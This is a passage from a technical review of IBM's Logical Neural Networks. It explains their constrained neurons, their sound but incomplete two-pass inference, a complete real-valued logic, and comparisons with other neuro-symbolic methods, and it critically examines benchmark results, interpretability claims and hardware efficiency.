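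An LNN can therefore learn from inconsistency alone, without labelled answers. But training could also remove contradictions by making every bound too wide to conflict with another. To prevent this in one experiment, Riegel and colleagues added terms to the objective that favoured staying close to the original facts and keeping the bounds tight.

Designers can also use the penalty to forbid certain conclusions, by adding a formula that becomes contradictory whenever the network draws one of them. They have to freeze that formula's weights, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by switching the formula off.

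Unrestricted training could also change what a neuron means. With two inputs and weights of 1, raising β from 1 to 2 changes x + y − 1 into x + y, and the "and" has become an "or". To prevent this, Riegel and colleagues impose two constraints on every "and" neuron:

- β − wᵢα ≤ 1 − α for each input i, so that one false input makes the output false;
- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ α, so that the output is true when all the inputs are true.

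With α = 0.8, weights of 1 and a bias of 1 fail the second constraint, because two inputs of 0.8 give only 0.6. Weights of 1.5 and a bias of 1.4 satisfy both constraints. Two inputs of 0.8 then give 0.8, and inputs of 1 and 0.2 give 0.2.

The constraints make training harder. They require a special optimiser and prevent any weight from reaching zero, so the network can't drop an irrelevant input unless the designer relaxes the constraints with extra "slack" variables. Training is also harder because the function f is flat wherever it cuts values off, which leaves no gradient to follow there.

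The paper's answer to both problems is a tailored activation function, which changes shape as the weights change. The neuron computes s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. For "and", with W as the sum of the weights and w_max as the largest, straight lines then join four points:

| Weighted sum s | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| W − α·w_max | 1 − α |
| α·W | α |
| W | 1 |

With α = 0.8 and two weights of 1, inputs of 0.8 and 0.8 again give 0.8, and inputs of 1 and 0.2 again give 0.2, this time without any constraints. As long as α is below 1, the function also has a slope everywhere.

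When the weights are unequal, a neuron can depart from classical logic. Suppose a has a weight of 1, b has a weight of 0.1, a is completely true and b is completely false. The output of "a and b" is then about 0.91, which counts as true. The main paper describes the function as guaranteeing classical results for classical inputs, but its supplement acknowledges this exception and defends it because an input with a low weight should have little influence. That is reasonable for learning, but it means nobody can tell what a trained neuron does from its label alone.

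The new function also complicates the downward pass. If "a and b" is exactly 0 and a is known to be true, then b must be false. But running the tailored function in reverse forces both inputs to 0, which wrongly puts a in contradiction. Riegel and colleagues deal with this by combining the reverse calculation with a logical rule and keeping the looser of the two bounds.

### What the passes can miss

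A variant of the LNN computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each statement. For "a or b", the lower bound is the larger of the two lower bounds for a and b, and the upper bound is the sum of their upper bounds, capped at 1. If a and b each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of "a or b" is between 0.6 and 1, however the two are related. Riegel and colleagues prove that if the starting bounds are consistent with at least one assignment of probabilities, the final bounds enclose the probability of each statement under every such assignment. The bounds may be wider than necessary, although Riegel says they are exact when the graph of formulas has no loops. The variant's formulas have no weights, so the proof does not cover a network with learned weights.

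Four short clauses show how much the passes can miss:

- a ∨ b
- a ∨ ¬b
- ¬a ∨ b
- ¬a ∨ ¬b

Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In classical logic the formulas can't all be true, because the first two together imply a, whether or not b is true, and the last two imply ¬a.

An LNN with ordinary Łukasiewicz logic finds no contradiction in these four clauses when all are marked completely true and a and b start unknown, with bounds of 0 and 1. In this logic, "or" is the sum of the two values, capped at 1. The first clause therefore requires a to be at least 1 minus the upper bound on b, which is 1 − 1 = 0, so the lower bound on a stays at 0. The other three clauses don't tighten any bounds either, so the passes stop at once.

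The choice of logic is part of the explanation. In Łukasiewicz logic the clauses are consistent, because each adds up to 1 when a and b are both 0.5. This is also the only solution, since the clauses amount to a + b ≥ 1, a ≥ b, b ≥ a and a + b ≤ 1. But the network still allows a and b to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because it stores a separate range for each statement and cannot record a fact about the two together, such as a + b ≥ 1. The bounds in the probability variant don't move either, even though no assignment of probabilities makes all four clauses certain.

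Riegel's slides acknowledge the general problem, describing the two-pass algorithm as sound (it derives only what follows) but not complete (it does not derive everything that follows), because it does not track dependencies between truth values. IBM's broader descriptions go further. Gray said in a workshop talk abstract, *Opening Remarks & Logical Neural Networks*, that LNNs can perform classical deduction exactly, and IBM's toolkit page, *Logical Neural Networks*, says that their inference includes classical first-order theorem proving. An LNN can carry out individual classical steps exactly, but a full theorem prover would have refuted the four clauses.

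### A complete method, at a higher price

*Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (Fagin, Riegel and Gray, 2020) supplied the missing completeness with a different method. In its logic, a sentence lists several formulas and the combinations of values they may take together, so one sentence can express a + b ≥ 1 directly. The system has a single axiom, that every value is between 0 and 1, and six rules of inference. One rule keeps only the combinations that two sentences both allow. The most important rule removes combinations that conflict with the definitions of "and", "or" and the other operations. Applied to the four clauses, the rules leave only a = b = 0.5.

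The researchers prove that this system is sound and complete for any finite set of such sentences. The proof covers weighted formulas and almost every real-valued logic. They conclude that the system provides "provably sound and complete logical inference for LNNs". This claim holds for the logic in which an LNN's formulas are written, but the theorem does not show that the two-pass algorithm is complete.

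Fagin and colleagues applied the theory in a separate program, SoCRAtic, for Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic. It turns a question into linear inequalities and yes-or-no choices, and an optimisation program then looks for a solution. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of formulas and their parts. The problem is co-NP-hard in general, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

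They tested the program on larger versions of the four clauses, with 3 to 14 propositions. In Łukasiewicz logic it correctly found that the clauses could all be true, for instance with every proposition at 0.5. When they required each proposition to be close to 0 or 1, it correctly found no solution, as in classical logic. This check took 0.019 seconds with three propositions and 38 seconds with 14 propositions and 16,384 clauses. In Gödel logic the largest case took nearly 12 minutes. LNNs use the two passes because, according to Riegel's slides, IBM wanted a method that needed less computation and could run on standard neural-network software.

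The theorem was also limited to propositional logic, as Badia, Fagin and Noguera point out in *New Foundations of Reasoning via Real-Valued First-Order Logics* (2025). Their paper addresses the first-order case.

### Two other ways to combine rules with learning

Logic Tensor Networks also use real-valued logic, but they represent each object as a vector. A predicate such as Smokes is a learned function that takes a person's vector and returns a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vectors and functions to make the rules as true as possible. This approach suits images and other raw data, which an LNN can use only after another system turns them into statements with truth bounds. But the individual numbers in a vector have no meaning, and the trained network produces an answer without a chain of logical steps.

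Markov logic networks attach one weight to each whole rule and use the weights to assign a probability to every possible state of the world. With a weight of 2, each broken instance of a rule makes a world about 7.4 (e²) times less probable. Such a network handles the four clauses easily. Each of the four combinations of truth values for a and b breaks exactly one clause, so all four are equally likely if the weights are equal.

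Riegel argues that LNNs are better suited to exact logic, which a Markov logic network reaches only as its weights become infinite and a Logic Tensor Network only with unlimited training data. An LNN also gives the same answer every time and can list the steps behind it, whereas Markov logic networks usually estimate probabilities by random sampling. But because a Markov logic network assigns probabilities to complete worlds, it can represent how statements depend on one another, which an LNN cannot do with separate bounds for each statement.

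## How Logical Neural Networks did in tests, and what their explanations cover

In the founding paper, Riegel and colleagues tested LNNs on a set of conflicting rules, on queries over a large store of facts, and on theorem proving. IBM's later papers applied them to language tasks and to learning rules from data.

### The founding paper's tests

"Smokers and friends" is a small test problem with some facts about which of eight people smoke, have cancer or are friends with each other, and rules such as "friends of smokers smoke". Riegel and colleagues took five rules from earlier work on Logic Tensor Networks and added three that a Markov logic network had learned. Together the eight rules produced 121 contradictions, 117 of them at two of the added rules, but none remained after training.

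Training achieved this by loosening rules and facts. The lower bound on "friends of smokers smoke" ended at about 0.65, whereas the same rule had scored 96% satisfied in a Logic Tensor Network despite facts that count against it. The lower figure seems more sensible for a rule of thumb with exceptions. But the researchers did not measure whether the loosened rules would correctly predict the habits of a ninth person.

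The Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM) is a larger test, with 14 queries about an invented university. Answering them takes some inference. For example, someone listed only as a graduate student must also count as a student. The team loaded 102,707 facts into an LNN with 257 nodes, which settled after three rounds of passes. It found all the right answers, matching Stardog, a conventional reasoner. Two other conventional systems, Virtuoso and Blazegraph, found 72% and 78% of them on average, and none of the four gave a wrong answer. The team also inserted incorrect rules, and the LNN used the resulting contradictions to locate the faulty nodes and reduce their influence on later steps.

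To test theorem proving, the researchers started with 937 commonsense problems from TPTP, a standard library of more than 22,000 problems. They removed every problem that used functions or equality, which LNNs did not support. This left 25, less than 3% of the original set, and the LNN proved all of them within seconds. The result doesn't mean that LNNs can prove everything that is provable, since the two passes cannot refute even the four short clauses described earlier.

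### Answering questions from a knowledge base

*Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy*, a 2023 survey by Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, lists three applications of LNNs: text-based games, question answering, and entity linking (matching a name in a sentence to the right entry in a knowledge base).

The question-answering system is NSQA, which Kapanipathi, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Leveraging Abstract Meaning Representation for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. It answers questions from DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. One of the paper's examples asks which actors starred in Spanish movies produced by Benicio del Toro. NSQA handles it in four steps:

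1. A neural parser turns the sentence into a graph of its meaning, with a special node for the unknown actor.
2. An entity linker matches "Spanish" and "Benicio del Toro" to the DBpedia entries for Spain and the man.
3. A program finds the shortest path through the graph from the unknown actor to each entry, and a neural model matches the links on those paths to DBpedia relations.
4. The LNN takes the resulting formula and reasons over DBpedia's facts to find the answer.

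For an actor a, the formula amounts to ∃m: Starring(m, a) ∧ Country(m, Spain) ∧ Producer(m, Del Toro), where m is a movie.

NSQA reached an F1 score of 44.45 on LC-QuAD 1.0, a set of mostly multi-step questions, against 33 for the best earlier system in the comparison. On QALD-9, which has only 150 test questions, it scored 31.26 against 29.81. These comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. Another system had a reported score of 68 on a different selection of LC-QuAD questions, but scored 29.2 when Kapanipathi and colleagues tested it under their own conditions.

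The LNN accounts for only a small part of the lead. On 200 development questions from LC-QuAD, NSQA scored 40.5 with the LNN and 37.6 when a fixed procedure translated the formula directly into a database query. The 2.9-point difference is equivalent to about six more questions answered perfectly. The LNN used two kinds of rule. Type rules eliminated readings of the question that clashed with DBpedia's categories. Place rules, which the researchers added by hand, handled questions such as whether Natalie Portman was born in the United States, since DBpedia generally lists a city as the birthplace and the question asks about a country.

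The version without the LNN also lacked these rules, so the experiment cannot separate the network's effect from that of the rules. A conventional reasoner with the same rules might have done just as well. The bigger obstacle was the relation-matching model earlier in the pipeline. Its F1 was only 0.55 (on a scale of 0 to 1) on the LC-QuAD development questions, so many formulas were probably wrong before they reached the LNN.

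### Matching names to entries

The LNN had a larger role in entity linking. In the question "Who composed soundtrack of Cameron's Titanic?", "Titanic" means the 1997 film, but its spelling matches the DBpedia entry for the ship perfectly and the entry for the film less well. DBpedia's link between the film and James Cameron is a better clue than the spelling.

*LNN-EL* (Jiang, Gurajada and colleagues, 2021) uses rules written by an expert to combine such clues. One rule might accept an entry if its name is similar enough to the word in the question and its description fits the other names in the question. Another might accept it if the spelling is close and many other entries link to it. The rules are joined by "or", and training sets the thresholds and weights so that the right entry outscores the wrong ones.

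The researchers compared LNN-EL with BLINK, a large neural entity linker trained on all of Wikipedia, and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted clues without "and" or "or". They also tried BLINK's score as an extra clue. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of questions.

| System | LC-QuAD | QALD-9 | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tuned by hand | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.5 |
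| Logistic regression | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| LNN-EL | 87.6 | 88.5 | 85.1 |
| BLINK | 87.0 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Logistic regression with BLINK | 90.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| LNN-EL with BLINK | 90.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 |

Learning clearly improved on hand tuning, but the benefit of logic is harder to see. On LC-QuAD, logistic regression came within a point of LNN-EL, and with BLINK's score added, logistic regression was slightly ahead. LNN-EL led by about two to four points on the other two datasets, but the QALD-9 test contains only 174 names, so LNN-EL's lead there is three to seven names.

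The evidence for learning from less data is better for LNN-EL. After training on the 408 questions in QALD-9, it scored 83.1 on WebQSP, only two points below the version trained on WebQSP itself. Rules learned from LC-QuAD, which has about ten times as many questions as QALD-9, transferred less well, scoring 78.9 on WebQSP.

### Learning the rules themselves

People wrote the rules for both NSQA and LNN-EL. In *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021), Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues tried to learn rules from data instead. The user supplies a template, such as "R(x, z) if P(x, y) and Q(y, z)", and a list of relations that could stand in for P and Q. Each candidate has a weight, and training raises the weights of the candidates that give right answers.

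In a simple test, an agent had to cross a grid with obstacles. After about 20 training grids, the method had learned nearly perfect rules, including a rule to go south if the target lies south and the next cell south is free. NeuralLP, an earlier rule learner, needed far more grids.

The main test was filling gaps in knowledge bases. Given a person and the relation "speaks", for instance, a system ranks the possible languages. One rule that the LNN learned from a collection of general facts was:

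PersonLanguage(p, l) ← Nationality(p, n) ∧ SpokenIn(l, n)

Under this rule, a person speaks a language if they are a national of a country where it is spoken. The rule has exceptions, but it is easy to understand.

Sen and colleagues scored each system by its mean reciprocal rank. A right answer ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores, here multiplied by 100.

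| Knowledge base | LNN rules | Best other rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship (family relations) | 81.9 | 70.3 |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| FB15K-237 (general facts) | 30.7 | 28.8 |

These are the strongest results for LNNs against comparable systems, but the comparison covers only methods that learn rules and leaves out those that represent objects as vectors. The best-performing design also made little use of LNN logic. It treated every path of relations through the knowledge base as a candidate and combined the paths in a neuron with non-negative weights. That neuron lacks the other constraints that make an LNN neuron act as "and" or "or", so the result is close to a weighted vote among paths.

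### Logic inside the network or beside it

IBM's central design choice, to put the logic inside the network, has some support from a review of neuro-symbolic language systems. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) checked 59 studies against five goals: reasoning, coping with unfamiliar data, being interpretable, learning from little data, and transferring to new domains. Systems with logic compiled into the network met the most goals. However, more than 80% of the studies left out their code or details of the computers used, and their definitions of reasoning differed, which weakens the evidence.

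Chen (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, which favours a language model with a separate solver. The study's first experiment gave each network the four possible pairs of true and false inputs with their outputs, and the network had to work out which of 16 logical operations produced the outputs. Chen excluded IBM's LNN from the study because its designer must choose the operations before training. The study's own "LNN", short for Logic Neural Network, is a different design in which each neuron learns its operation, so its results are not evidence about IBM's LNN.

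Chen objects more broadly that people must write formulas for every new subject, which limits IBM's LNN to problems with known, well-defined rules. The hand-written place rules in NSQA are an example. The work of Sen and colleagues partly answers this objection, because training chose the relations, but a person still had to supply the template.

The study's evidence for a separate solver is also weak. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, Chen's combination of a small language model and a solver was right 54.5% of the time, while the same model reasoning in words was right 60.6% of the time. Chen blames errors in translating sentences into the solver's language. The main model, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023, and language models have since become much better at such translation.

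### Where the explanations stop

Riegel and colleagues claim that users can interpret an LNN through its formulas, audit an answer by following the chain of inferences, and control the network by adding logical constraints. LNN-EL illustrates the first claim. One version combined BLINK's score with a clue called Box, which uses vectors to find entries that are connected in DBpedia. On WebQSP, it did slightly worse than the version without Box. The weights suggest that Box was the reason. The group of rules containing it had a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.42 when Box was removed, so the other clues in the group also counted for little. An engineer could therefore see which clue to remove, although removing it raised F1 by only 0.2 points.

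Readable rules also let users spot bad reasoning. Alongside the sensible rule about languages, Sen and colleagues list one that infers where a film was released from where a member of its crew got married. This rule may have been right often enough in training to receive its weight, but a user who sees it can decide not to rely on it.

The explanation stops wherever a rule takes its input from an opaque model. Suppose BLINK gives the 1997 film a score of 0.9. An LNN-EL user can see the score, its weight and its effect on the result, but not why BLINK scored the film higher than the ship. On WebQSP, adding BLINK raised LNN-EL's F1 from 85.1 to 92.3, so the more accurate version also has the larger gap in its explanation. NSQA has a similar gap because it relies mainly on neural models to turn the question into a formula, though a user can catch a misreading by comparing the formula with the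 question.

Large networks are also hard to follow. Chen points out that nobody can follow a line of reasoning through 640 logic gates, the number in one of the study's networks. Individual neurons in IBM's networks are easier to understand because each belongs to a formula with a known meaning, but most people still couldn't follow a chain of hundreds.

Most of the evidence that these explanations are useful comes from examples that the researchers chose and interpreted themselves. These show that an expert can read the rules. Researchers would have to test users to find out whether other people understand the rules, or trust them only when they should, for instance by checking whether a trace helps users spot wrong answers.

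### Speed, memory and a redesign

LNNs don't suit current hardware well. In *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) profiled seven neuro-symbolic systems, including the LNN, and found that such systems usually respond more slowly than purely neural ones and that their symbolic steps spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. According to *Towards Cognitive AI Systems* (2024), symbolic work took 45.4% of an LNN's running time and neural work took 54.6%. Moving data slowed both parts, because inference runs in two directions and the symbolic part reads memory irregularly. *REASON* (2026), which proposes specialised hardware for such reasoning, also identifies memory as the main limit on symbolic steps.

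A small network can take little computing time. One version of LNN-EL had 72 adjustable numbers and took about a hundredth of a second per question, while looking up the candidate entries and computing the clues took 20 to 33 seconds.

In *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024), IBM researchers Carrow, Erwin and colleagues write that LNNs cannot use graphics processors to run faster and have no method for learning logic from data. The claim about learning seems too strong, since Sen and colleagues developed such a method, though it needs a template. The inability to use graphics processors is a setback, because IBM had wanted LNNs to run on standard neural-network software.

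Their replacement keeps the LNN's weighted "and" and "or" but gives up first-order logic, and they tested it only on classifying the rows of a table. The network alternates layers of "and" and "or" neurons, and a negative weight means "not". During training, a second algorithm replaces conditions that have low weights with others to try. With about 1,000 adjustable numbers, the network came within 2% on average of random forests, a strong standard method, across 22 datasets.

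The paper also calls its model's accuracy statistically similar to that of Neural Additive Models, another readable design, which learns a separate curve for each column of the table. This claim is generous, because the additive models did better on 20 of the 22 datasets and tied on the other two. The statistical test compared the two sets of scores as wholes, without pairing scores from the same dataset.

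The new network's advantage is in its explanations, which are lists of conditions. One explanation of a house-price prediction in California has eight, including an average of at most 4.201 rooms and a median income between 2.192 and 2.879. The average explanation had 14.8 conditions, compared with 21.3 items for the additive models. To check that the explanations matched the network's behaviour, Carrow and colleagues altered the data one column at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. The columns that the explanations ranked as important were generally those whose alteration reduced accuracy most, with a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the additive models. Fifteen conditions is still a lot to take in, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not run a user study to test how useful the explanations are in practice.
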